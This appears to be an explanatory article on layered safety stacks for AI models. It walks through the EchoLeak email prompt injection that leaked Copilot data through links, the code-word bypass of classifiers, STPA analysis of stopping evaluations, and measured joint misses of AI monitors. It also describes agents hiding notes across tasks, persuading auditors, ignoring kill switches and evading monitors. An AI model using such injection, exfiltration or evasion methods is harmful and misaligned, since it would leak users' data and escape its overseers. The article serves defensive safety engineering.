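The register below is for an example assistant that answers questions using an employee's email and internal files and can show links in its answers. Strangers can send it text by emailing the employee. The register lists one important assumption for each layer, before anyone has tried to close the gaps.

| Layer | Inputs | Guarantee | Assumption | Guarantor | Check | If it is false |
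|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Email from outside | Catches text that tries to instruct the assistant | Attacks resemble those in its training data | Nobody | New attacks from outside testers | Keep outside email away from internal files |
| Assistant's model | The employee's question, email and files | Does only what the employee asked | No stranger's instructions reach it | Injection classifier, in part | Instructions planted in a test mailbox | Answer from internal files only |
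| Link filter | Draft answer | Removes links to outside addresses | It recognises every link the display can show | Nobody | Same test answers through filter and display | Show plain text |
| Browser policy | Displayed answer | Loads content from approved addresses only | No approved service will pass requests to other addresses | Nobody | Review of every approved service | Take the service off the list |

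The second row is the easiest to misread. It has a guarantor, but a classifier that catches most attacks doesn't satisfy the assumption that none reach the model.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, made all four assumptions false in a single attack. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public information but doesn't reproduce it. An email to an employee carried hidden instructions past the injection classifier. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the model followed those instructions and put internal data into a web address in its answer. The link filter didn't catch the address. The browser policy would have blocked a request to an unknown site, but it allowed one to a Microsoft service, which passed the request on without the employee having to click anything.

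So the model relied on the classifier, the display relied on the link filter, and the browser policy relied on an approved service not to act as a relay. OpenAI's package store later failed in much the same way. The official vulnerability record, as published by the public database GCVE, puts EchoLeak in a class of weakness concerning "output used by a downstream component", which is a fair description of an interface.

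Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. It reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Hindsight makes the right rows easy to write, but at least the link row was foreseeable. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, reported in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which an email also led the assistant to put private data into a link, though the user then had to click it. After that, anyone writing a register should have asked whether the filter recognised every possible link. The relay was harder to predict, but the question "what else can this service do?" applies to anything on an approved list.

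A register might also have shortened the repair, which took five months. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, called this very long for such a flaw. He attributed part of the delay to the time needed to involve the right Microsoft teams and explain the problem to them. Aim sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in making the danger sound serious, but his explanation is plausible for a flaw that crossed at least four layers. A first fix in April was incomplete, and Microsoft found further problems in May.

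Similar products need their own rows. In 2025, researchers found that an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send inbox data to an outside address. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring only its own computers might have missed it. Such monitoring relies on the assumption that stolen data will leave through those computers.

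The rows also need regular review. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded another flaw that could disclose information. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and had already fixed it, with no known exploitation. The record doesn't identify the layers involved.

### Removing an interface by design

Removing a troublesome interface may be the best way to deal with it. Anthropic did this with a pair of input and output classifiers that a code word such as "food flavorings" could defeat. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the pair, used the input classifier to block attempts to get around the output classifier. The output classifier therefore depended on the assumption that no disguised answer would reach it, which the input classifier was supposed to guarantee. It couldn't, because an attacker can scatter pieces of a harmful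 request through harmless-looking text for the model to reassemble.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the replacement an exchange classifier. As the model writes its reply, the classifier repeatedly checks it against the conversation. The same classifier sees both the code word and its explanation, so its design no longer depends on an assumption about what another classifier has caught.

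The researchers paid people to attack four successive systems with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one method of attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The last system also added a probe, a calculation on the main model's internal activity that takes very little compute.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attack queries | Real-world queries refused |
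|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Removing the interface roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities and the number of refusals, but required 50% more computing. The large reductions in computing came later, from using lightweight checks to decide which exchanges needed a more computationally intensive one.

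The vulnerability counts are small. If the old pair and the first exchange classifier were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems combined had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. The comparison isn't clean because the researchers changed the questions and rewards along the way. The old output classifier was also smaller than the exchange classifier, so some of the improvement may come from size. Still, there is a strong reason to expect an improvement, and the results are consistent with one.

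In roughly 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the previous system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The cheaper design also has an interface between its stages. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, which never receives the rest. The design therefore assumes that the probe will flag anything harmful. For the earlier two-stage system, the researchers set the threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of known attacks, which is a sensible check but gives little evidence about unknown ones. This interface still needs a row in the register, though it is easier to manage than the old one because both stages process the same conversation and one team can measure both.

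### Can a learned layer guarantee anything?

Much of a safety stack consists of trained models, which can always be wrong. A sceptic could fairly say that a register of contracts presents guesses as engineering guarantees.

Part of the answer is to use firm guarantees where possible. Microsoft (2025) divides its defences against prompt injection into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack by design. It prefers the deterministic ones for their "hard guarantees" but accepts that detecting injections reliably is still an open problem. It therefore designs its products expecting some injections to succeed, and tries to make them harmless by limiting what an assistant can read, blocking known ways of sending data out and asking the user to approve risky actions. Microsoft gives developers the same advice.

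But a deterministic, or "hard", layer also depends on its assumptions. It can reliably follow a rule that isn't enough. The deterministic browser policy in EchoLeak enforced its list of approved services correctly, but it failed because one of those services could relay requests.

Fixed rules also can't replace every learned layer. ContrAgent can enforce a limit on refunds, but a developer needs a classifier to judge whether a paragraph of chemistry would help someone make a weapon. Bensalem and colleagues reply to the sceptic that a guarantee can be a probability, and that a learned component can have a contract as long as someone measures how often the contract holds. This works for accidents and ordinary errors, but much less well against an attacker, who searches for the cases in which the layer fails. Prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded far more often when the attacker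 could adapt over many attempts, so a register that recorded only the rate for single attempts would mislead anyone who relied on it.

The entry for a learned layer should give a measured rate, the date, the model version and how hard the testers tried. The next layer's assumption has to allow for that rate. If a filter catches 99% of outside links, the team responsible for the display can't assume that none will get through, and the same is true at any rate below 100%. The team has to plan for the links that get through, or find another layer that is guaranteed to block them.

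## Analysing who controls what across the whole stack

An assumption register helps people check a safety stack one layer at a time, but it is less useful for finding how the layers affect one another. A stack can do something dangerous even when every layer works as specified. Finding such hazards requires a map of who or what can constrain the system, what actions they can take, and what information they act on.

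*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives several examples from engineering, including the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's touchdown sensors, which were on its legs, were known to give false signals as the legs unfolded. The landing software had to shut down the engines as soon as it detected touchdown. Nobody had written a requirement to ignore the early signals, so the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and the software could each have passed tests when checked separately.

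According to the handbook, checking parts separately works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops, and if analysts can examine the interactions two at a time. AI agents break these conditions. An agent that meets a block may try another route, so strengthening one layer can send more attempts to a weaker one. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning also depends on the agent.

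### Leveson's criticism of barrier models

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks most safety tools rest on an outdated idea of accidents. In the traditional view, an accident is a chain of failures, and engineers prevent it by making parts more reliable or putting barriers between one failure and the next. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) accepts that parts still fail. But software doesn't wear out, and it usually causes harm by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control, and asks which limits the system must stay within and who or what keeps it there.

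Her main example is the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed would not react with the catalyst. It did react and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed the outlet to the flare, as designed, to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices. None of the protective equipment had failed. The belief had once been correct, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests.

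In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) classes the Swiss cheese model as a chain model, along with the domino model of the 1930s, in which the first domino to fall knocks over all the others. Elsewhere she wrote that James Reason had "reinvented the domino model" using slices of cheese.

Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, calls this a misreading. In a row of dominoes, the first to fall is sufficient to bring down the last. In Reason's model, the next barrier will normally hold when one fails, so each failure is necessary for the accident but not sufficient. Hopkins adds that Reason's latent failures already include organisational problems. He accepts that real barriers often depend on one another but doesn't blame the model for that. He also finds Leveson's approach "very similar to Reason's".

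The two sides are partly arguing about different versions of the model. Reason published many versions, and Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, considers equating Reason's work with the cheese picture a simplification. Underwood and Waterson (2014), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, compared a version of the model with Leveson's by applying both to the train derailment at Grayrigg in England. They concluded that the Swiss cheese model still offers a way to think about whole systems, and that Leveson's more thorough method may suit research better than everyday investigation.

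Hopkins is right about what Reason meant. But the Moerdijk accident is hard to fit into the Swiss cheese model, because the protection system that closed the outlet worked, but closing the outlet made another protection inadequate. Hopkins also defends the Swiss cheese model as a way of learning from past accidents. AI developers need to do that too, but they also change their AI models every few months and have to find new hazards before an accident happens.

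### How STPA works

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for analysing who controls what across the whole stack. A developer could apply its four steps to a hacking test that runs with the classifiers off in an outside supplier's sandbox.

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that the people responsible refuse to accept, such as damage to an outside organisation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. Here one hazard is that an agent can act on systems outside the exercise. Turning the hazard round gives a constraint: agents must not be able to act outside the exercise.
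2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a map of controllers, the actions each can take, and the feedback each receives. A controller can be a person, a team or a piece of software. Each has a process model, its picture of what is happening in the thing it controls.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For every action on the map, the analyst asks how it could cause a hazard if a controller failed to give it, gave it wrongly, gave it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon or applied it too long.
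4. **Write loss scenarios.** These explain why each unsafe action might happen, and why a correct action might have no effect.

The last step is the hardest to do thoroughly. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a formal procedure for it, to help newcomers who get stuck and to let reviewers look for missing scenarios. The procedure covers four situations: the controller had correct information but made a bad decision, the controller's information was wrong or late, the decision was right but the command never got through, or the command got through but the system didn't respond as expected.

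The process model connects STPA to the assumption register. An on-call engineer who believes that a sandbox is sealed will interpret every alert on that basis. The register lists this belief as an assumption of the monitoring layer. Analysts using STPA also identify the action that depends on the belief and the information that would correct the belief in time.

### Stopping an evaluation, in four forms

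In a hacking test, stopping the evaluation is the most important action once the sandbox has failed. The table shows how each of the four forms applies to it.

| Form | When it is unsafe | A scenario that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Agents are attacking outside systems and the run continues | Staff take the attack for part of the exercise, as OpenAI's did in June, or two teams each expect the other to decide |
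| Given wrongly | Staff stop a harmless run while the dangerous one continues | The alert identifies a login that many runs share |
| Too early or too late | Too late: agents have already copied credentials. Too early: nobody has yet recorded which outside systems they reached | A manager has to approve the stop, or the shutdown erases the only logs |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Too soon: the run restarts with the route out still open. Too long: a new model goes into use without the test results | Staff check only the flaw they know about, or nobody has authority to restart |

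Stopping a harmless run out of caution is often acceptable, but the developer may then have to choose safeguards without knowing what the model can do.

The risk of stopping too early comes from treating the stop as a single action. Staff could instead cut the network connection at once to deal with the urgent hazard, and keep the machines intact to preserve evidence for investigators. This works only if whoever receives the alert can cut the connection.

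The fourth form is easy to skip because a stop command takes only a moment. But it applies if the analyst treats "stopped" as a condition that somebody has to maintain until certain checks are complete. The analysis then includes the restart, which deserves as much scrutiny as a launch.

Several controllers can stop a run or help to stop it, and they need different feedback.

| Controller | What it can do | Feedback it needs |
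|---|---|---|
| Evaluation lead | Start, stop and restart the run | Every outside connection, compared with the agreed scope, and the result of a fresh containment test before a restart |
| On-call responder | Stop the run at any hour | What is normal for this test, earlier alerts about the same agents, and confirmation that every process and login has ended |
| Automatic monitor | Block an action and page someone | Network records that agents can't alter, as well as transcripts |
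| Supplier of the sandbox | Cut the network connection | Traffic leaving the machines, and word from the developer of anything odd in the transcripts |
| The model under test | End its own task | Confirmation that the command to end the task worked |

Most of this information already exists somewhere, but it may not reach the person who can stop the run. The map shows such a gap as an action with no feedback arrow.

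### What published frameworks leave unassigned

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) presented such a map for AI companies in June, a month before the companies disclosed their incidents. The researchers studied a coding agent working inside a generic developer. They had no access to a real company's records, so they wrote their own description of how such a developer controls its agents, based on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and on laws such as California's SB 53.

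The analysis began with System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method related to STPA for examining a plan before anyone has designed the details. The analyst breaks the plan into rows, each listing a controller, its action, what it acts on, and the feedback it receives. If the plan doesn't specify one of these, the analyst records it as absent rather than guessing. In a second pass, the analyst compares the plan's requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marks each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown.

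The first pass produced 21 rows and about 50 points where the description was incomplete or inconsistent, though these were not necessarily missing safeguards. The companies had described their sandboxes, access controls and monitoring in some detail, and most of the points about these were about whether a control is strong enough, such as whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of code. The more serious omissions were in the higher layers, where people set the rules and decide when to change them.

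Four governance actions had no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model can reach
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The risk assessment and the incident reports are legal duties under SB 53, so an outsider might reasonably expect to learn who performs them.

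Four enforcement layers had the opposite problem. The documents describe access control, the list of commands an agent may run without approval, the automated tests for code changes that break security rules, and the sandbox, but they don't specify who writes the policy that each one enforces. A sandbox can enforce its list of permitted sites perfectly while the list grows longer every month. Code reviewers may not notice because they judge one change at a time, not the cumulative effect.

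Carlucci and colleagues also found that a senior safety officer can approve temporary internal deployment of a model before a full audit is complete, but they found no named counterpart with authority to contract a deployment. This asymmetry is limited, because their table of control relationships also gives the safety officer "scaling decisions", which include restricting the scope of deployment. But the table names no one who can pull back a model already in use because something has gone wrong. It also shows no feedback to the officer about either kind of decision, which seems at least as worrying.

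The findings also overlap, so counting them as nine separate problems would be a mistake. The missing authority to scale back a deployment is the same row as the missing executor for a pause, and the unowned access policy appears to be the one that the access controls enforce.

Most importantly, a company may have an owner for each of these actions and not have published the name, as Carlucci and colleagues stress. The generic developer could also overstate a company's controls, because it combines controls from several companies and a real one might have fewer. The public record also changes. OpenAI has since stated that its on-call staff can end an experiment, which fills in part of one missing row for one company.

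When a cell is empty, it is therefore useful to ask the developer a question such as "Who can withdraw this model from internal use tonight, and how would they know to do it?" If someone has that responsibility, the answer will be short.

### Delay and gradual erosion

For the STPA part of the study, Carlucci and colleagues reduced the company to three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent. Both the team and the engineer can shut down an instance of the agent. The unsafe action they discuss most closely is a shutdown that the safety team orders too late, after the agent has produced something harmful. In two of their scenarios, this happens even though nothing has broken. In one, the team recognises the danger, but the company's procedure for approving a shutdown takes too long. In the other, the warning is stuck in a queue.

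The constraint behind both scenarios is simple to write down:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to serious harm

Suppose an alert takes 30 minutes to reach a reviewer, the decision takes another 30, and the shutdown takes 10. An agent that acts every 20 seconds will take 210 more actions in those 70 minutes. Only the first figure comes from published material, which gives it as the approximate delay after an interaction is complete. If "complete" means the end of a long run, the real delay is much longer. If something happened one hour into a ten-hour run, a reviewer would learn of it nine and a half hours later.

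Their longer list of scenarios includes ways a prompt stop can fail. The agent may have started other processes that keep running, or automated systems may already have picked up its harmful output. A shutdown may also need the agent's cooperation, which an unresponsive agent won't give. Anyone who tests a stop command should therefore check what is still running afterwards, not just whether the command returned without an error.

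The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks for harm that builds up through ordinary work. The analyst divides the work into functions, such as writing code, reviewing it and monitoring the agent, and asks what happens if several of them vary a little at the same time, each within acceptable limits. Carlucci and colleagues found four patterns:

- **Correlated drift.** Staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never fire and leave review rules unchanged as the workload grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressure and weaken the controls together.
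- **A sudden model change.** The company upgrades the agent overnight, while the monitors are still set for the old one.
- **A codebase full of the agent's own work.** The agent writes tests and documentation that later serve as the standard for judging its code, so its mistakes become part of the standard.
- **Review that starts from the agent's explanation.** The reviewer reads why the agent made a change, then confirms that account instead of judging the code independently.

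Correlated drift matters most for a layered stack, because it produces common-cause failures without any single bad decision. It can also happen when nobody changes anything. Anthropic reported that human reviewers of its monitoring results read roughly thirty summaries a week. If the number of agent sessions doubles and reviewers still read thirty, the share they read halves.

These patterns are plausible, and two of them resemble real events. AISI carried over a decision about internet access from weaker models to Mythos 5, and Anthropic's offline monitor caught far more when it couldn't read the agent's reasoning. But the FRAM results are the least certain in the study. FRAM is meant for observing how people really work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how people are supposed to work. It also assumes that everyone does their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that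 deliberately adapts to avoid the monitors. Leveson goes further and classes FRAM as a linear chain model.

Testing for erosion requires figures tracked over time, such as the delay between alert and intervention, the number and age of exceptions to sandbox rules, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. A framework document can't provide these. Some of the figures would help an attacker, so Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

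### How much depends on the analyst

Two earlier studies applied the same ideas to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) started from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The sketch concerned an agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to leak secret code. The safeguards included two AI monitors, a human auditor and regular erasure of the agent's memory.

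Mylius found several ways these safeguards could fail that the sketch had not made explicit. The agent might persuade the auditor that suspicious work was harmless. A bug might prevent the agent's memory from being erased, and nothing would confirm whether the erasure had worked. The agent might save information in files it was allowed to edit, and so carry plans from one task to the next.

Mylius also applied the four forms to "shut down deployment". In his scenario for a shutdown that comes too late, staff detect the theft but, under commercial pressure, let an important project continue with closer monitoring, because security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown.

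Some of Mylius's analysis looks prescient. In 2026, OpenAI's agents left one another notes in a package store they were allowed to write to, which is close to his scenario about files. Still, a long list of possible failures is likely to contain a few that come true. The safety case was also a sketch that didn't aim to be exhaustive, so its omissions are weak evidence that STPA would improve a finished one. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these omissions.

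*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STAMP, the theory of accidents behind STPA, to build a general table of prompts for other analysts. The table links traits of AI systems, such as speed, deception and awareness of their situation, to the part of a control loop that each could disrupt. For example, the rows on a "kill switch" describe an AI with its own goals that obeys the command only when doing so doesn't interfere with those goals.

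The table adds possible causes to look for, but doesn't test an existing safety argument. Barrett and colleagues tried it on an invented case, an intelligence agency whose AI reads chat messages for signs of a bomb plot, and found that many rows applied. They studied a single loop in which humans control a process that includes an AI. They left out groups of agents, AI controllers and the layers of management above the human controllers. They don't claim completeness or compare their approach with others.

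Three studies that followed the same method treated shutdown differently, which shows how much analysts' choices matter. Mylius included a shutdown that lasts too long. Barrett and colleagues considered a controller who wrongly decides that an AI is safe and puts it back into use. Carlucci and colleagues left the duration column blank for both of their shutdown commands, so someone who read only their study would not be prompted to examine the restart.

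Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards, but they argue that the method lets others inspect such judgements. This is an advantage over an unstructured workshop only if somebody does inspect them. They used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and another instance to group them into a few dozen types. They checked the results, but warn that the model may have influenced which scenarios they considered.

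The three studies agree on much, including the danger of a late stop, but they aren't independent of each other. Fillingham is an author of two, and Mylius gave comments or advice on both. None of the three had access to a developer's internal data.

Evidence from other industries is encouraging but limited. The 2018 handbook states that in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found, and more. Leveson was more cautious in 2026, writing that there had been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, an older method in which a team looks for deviations from normal operation. She added that the published comparisons often had weaknesses, such as inexperienced STPA teams. In the one she considers best, at a fertiliser plant, an expert HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a valve requirement, which later contributed to a hydrogen fire. This comparison covers only one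 plant, and the account comes from Leveson, who developed STPA.

This kind of analysis may not need much staff time. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. A developer could start by mapping one dangerous action, such as stopping an evaluation, and then extend the map. It would still have to rank the results itself, because Carlucci and colleagues deliberately gave no estimates of likelihood or severity.

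The analyst's first and most consequential choice is where the system ends. Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary around the developer. Mylius did the same and also left out everything before deployment, while Barrett and colleagues excluded interactions between separate systems. None of these analyses includes an outside company that supplies a test sandbox, so an analyst could complete any of them without asking whether Irregular and its customers agreed about the internet connection.

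## Measuring joint failure and testing the assembled stack

A register or a control map can show where harm might pass between layers, but not how much of it does. That requires measuring the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful cases that every layer fails to stop. Developers usually report a separate miss rate for each layer, and multiplying these rates together gives a reliable estimate of the joint rate only if the layers fail independently.

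### What a gap does to the product rule

Multiplying is correct for independent layers. Three that each miss 10% of harmful cases would together miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one case in a thousand. A fourth such layer would make it one in ten thousand.

Now suppose that a share q of harmful cases falls into a gap where no layer can stop them, such as data leaving through a service that everyone has approved. If the layers miss shares m₁, m₂ and m₃ of the remaining cases, and do so independently, the joint miss rate is

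q + (1 − q) × m₁ × m₂ × m₃

With q at 1% and each layer missing 10% of the rest, this comes to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%.

A tester who scored the layers separately would measure a 10.9% miss rate for each (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) and would not see the gap. Multiplying the three rates gives a predicted joint miss rate of 0.13%, but the true rate is about 8.5 times that.

Adding a fourth layer with the same blind spot lowers the joint miss rate only from 1.10% to 1.01%. Halving each existing layer's miss rate outside the blind spot has the same effect. Halving the blind spot lowers the joint miss rate to 0.60%.

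The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the test includes cases from the gap. Testers often base their cases on the attacks that the layers were designed to stop, and better statistics can't make up for the cases they leave out. On such a test, each layer misses 10% of cases, and the joint miss rate comes out at 0.1% even if the tester scores all the layers together.

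Individual miss rates also only loosely constrain the joint rate. If three layers each miss 10.9%, their joint miss rate could be anything from zero to 10.9%. The contract calculation gave a floor that held however the failures overlapped, but for backup layers the only such guarantee is that the stack's miss rate is no higher than its best layer's.

Layers can fail together even without a gap between them, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose each layer misses 2% of easy cases and 18% of hard ones, and half the cases are hard. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if two layers fail independently on any given case, they jointly miss 1.64% of cases, more than the 1% found by multiplying their overall miss rates. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the general formula, in which the joint miss rate for two layers is the product of their individual rates plus a covariance.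 The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other.

The same article proposes a ratio for testing an AI model that reviews software written by another model. The ratio is the reviewer's miss rate on the other model's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws planted independently. It would be 1 if the two models' failures were independent. If the miss rates are 30% and 10%, the ratio is 3.

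### When two judges make the same mistakes

Yang measured joint misses for five layers that check an agent's actions before they run. The test had 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One layer was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text. The other four were AI judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models.

| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Product predicts | Missed by both |
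|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rule layer and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Opus also missed about half of the dangerous actions that Haiku missed, so adding it as a second judge helped far less than its own score suggested. The rules, which use no model output, mostly failed on different actions.

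Choosing a judge from another company didn't help much. A DeepSeek judge shared about as many misses with the others as the Claude judges shared among themselves. A likely explanation, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, is that AI companies train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same base models, so a different vendor is weak evidence of independence.

Yang couldn't establish how much of the overlap came from actions that are hard to judge. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. This uncertainty affects the choice of remedy, but the 29 joint misses occurred regardless of their cause.

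### How many layers a stack is worth

Yang converts a joint miss rate into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would perform equally well. If n independent layers each miss a share g of cases, together they miss gⁿ. Setting this equal to the measured joint rate P and taking logarithms gives

n = ln P ÷ ln g

When the layers have different miss rates, g is the geometric mean of those rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. If the layers are independent, the calculation then gives the actual number of layers.

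For the two judges, g is 0.105 and P is 0.052:

n = ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3

For the rule layer and one judge, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119 and P is 0.0125:

n = ln 0.0125 ÷ ln 0.119 ≈ 2.1

A second judge was therefore worth about a third of an independent layer, and the rule layer was worth a whole one. The value is slightly above 2 only because the pair did a little better than the product, and with seven joint misses that difference could be chance.

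In the earlier example with a 1% gap, the three layers are worth 2.04 independent layers, and a fourth raises this to 2.07. Adding more similar layers would never raise it to 2.1.

Reliability engineers have a simpler measure of common-cause failure, the beta factor, for which Yang cites the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. It is the share of one layer's failures in which a common cause makes the other layers fail too. For two layers with the same miss rate p, a simple version of the model is

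joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The two judges' results give a β of about 0.46, so a common cause would account for nearly half of each judge's misses. For the layers with the 1% gap, β is 0.01 ÷ 0.109, or about 0.09.

In the model, even a small common cause makes joint failure much more likely. Dung and Mai consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the techniques were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. With a β of 10%, they would all fail together about once in a hundred times. Yang's measure is better for comparing stacks, because β doesn't show how many independent layers a stack is equivalent to.

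Neither measure shows whether a layer works well. The rule layer missed 52.9% of 87 dangerous actions involving cloud systems and similar infrastructure, which the rules didn't cover. A layer with that miss rate would let through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two failed completely independently.

Yang's result for rules and judges is promising but may not hold generally. Yang found no correlation between the two, but the formal tests did not establish independence. The rule layer comes from Yang's own software, and the project behind that software produced all three sets of actions. On 558 risky scripts from another team, every layer missed most cases, and the rule-and-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

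### A better rule set that added no protection

Yang also added a pack of cloud-security rules to the rule layer. The layer's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, which a team responsible for it could reasonably have reported as a 20% improvement. (These rates are slightly higher than in the table because they count an action sent to a human as missed.)

To measure what the pack added to the whole stack, Yang took each possible set of three judges and counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but the rules caught. Across the four sets, the original rules caught 86 such actions, and the rules with the new pack caught the same 86. The pack did catch more of the dangerous cloud actions, but these were easy cases that all four judges had already caught.

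A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own but caught nine that the judges had missed. A fourth judge caught 22. These totals can count the same action more than once, and the result concerns only one rule pack, but one case is enough to show that a layer's own score doesn't reliably predict what it adds.

### When sending a case to a human counts as stopping it

Yang's layers could block an action, allow it, allow it with a warning or send it to a human for review. The study had no human reviewers, so Yang calculated every result twice, once counting a review as a catch and once as a failure to stop the action. Five conclusions differed between the two counts, mostly because the GPT-5.5 judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review.

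| Result | Review counts as caught | Review counts as not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions GPT-5.5 missed | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation between its misses and other judges' | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions it caught that all three Claude judges missed | 21 | 13 |
| Value of GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude judge, in layers | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

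Counting a review as a catch raised the GPT-5.5 judge's measured performance every time. That is justified only if a qualified person would have been available and would have stopped the action. OpenAI's alert of 27 June would not have counted, because the run continued after it. A developer can measure the human layer by sending staff realistic cases and counting how many they stop in time.

### What changes when an attacker adapts

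These figures are averages over a fixed list of actions, and nobody in the study was trying to get past the layers. The figures therefore don't measure the worst case. An attacker looks for actions that every layer misses. In the example with the 1% gap, an attacker who has found the gap succeeds every time.

In *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna, a small open model, using 100 harmful requests and an automated attack that they adapted to each safeguard in turn. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. Five of the seven made no clear difference, one reduced the success rate to 65%, and a guard model, which judges whether a request is harmful, reduced it to 3%. But a different automated attack, which made far fewer attempts, got past the guard model 19% of the time. A miss rate therefore means little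 unless the tester also describes the attacker.

Yang cites correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 between the safeguards in this study. Those figures come from an earlier version of the study, in which the results of some safeguards that did nothing matched only because they had faced the same attack. In the revised version, the researchers gave each safeguard its own attack runs and repeated them three times. They also ran the attack repeatedly with no safeguard, as a control.

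In the control, two runs against the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.62. Pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. Most of the apparent overlap between safeguards was therefore present without them, because the model gives in to some harmful requests more easily than others. This doesn't make the safeguards independent, but the study doesn't show that they fail together because they work in similar ways.

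The researchers then attacked the assembled stack and compared the results with predictions from the separate tests. For harmful requests, the predicted failure rate was the share of requests on which every safeguard had failed when tested alone.

| Measurement on Vicuna | Predicted from separate tests | Measured on the assembled stack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded, six safeguards without the guard model | 47% | 57% |
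| Harmful requests that succeeded, all seven safeguards | 1.7% | 2.3% |
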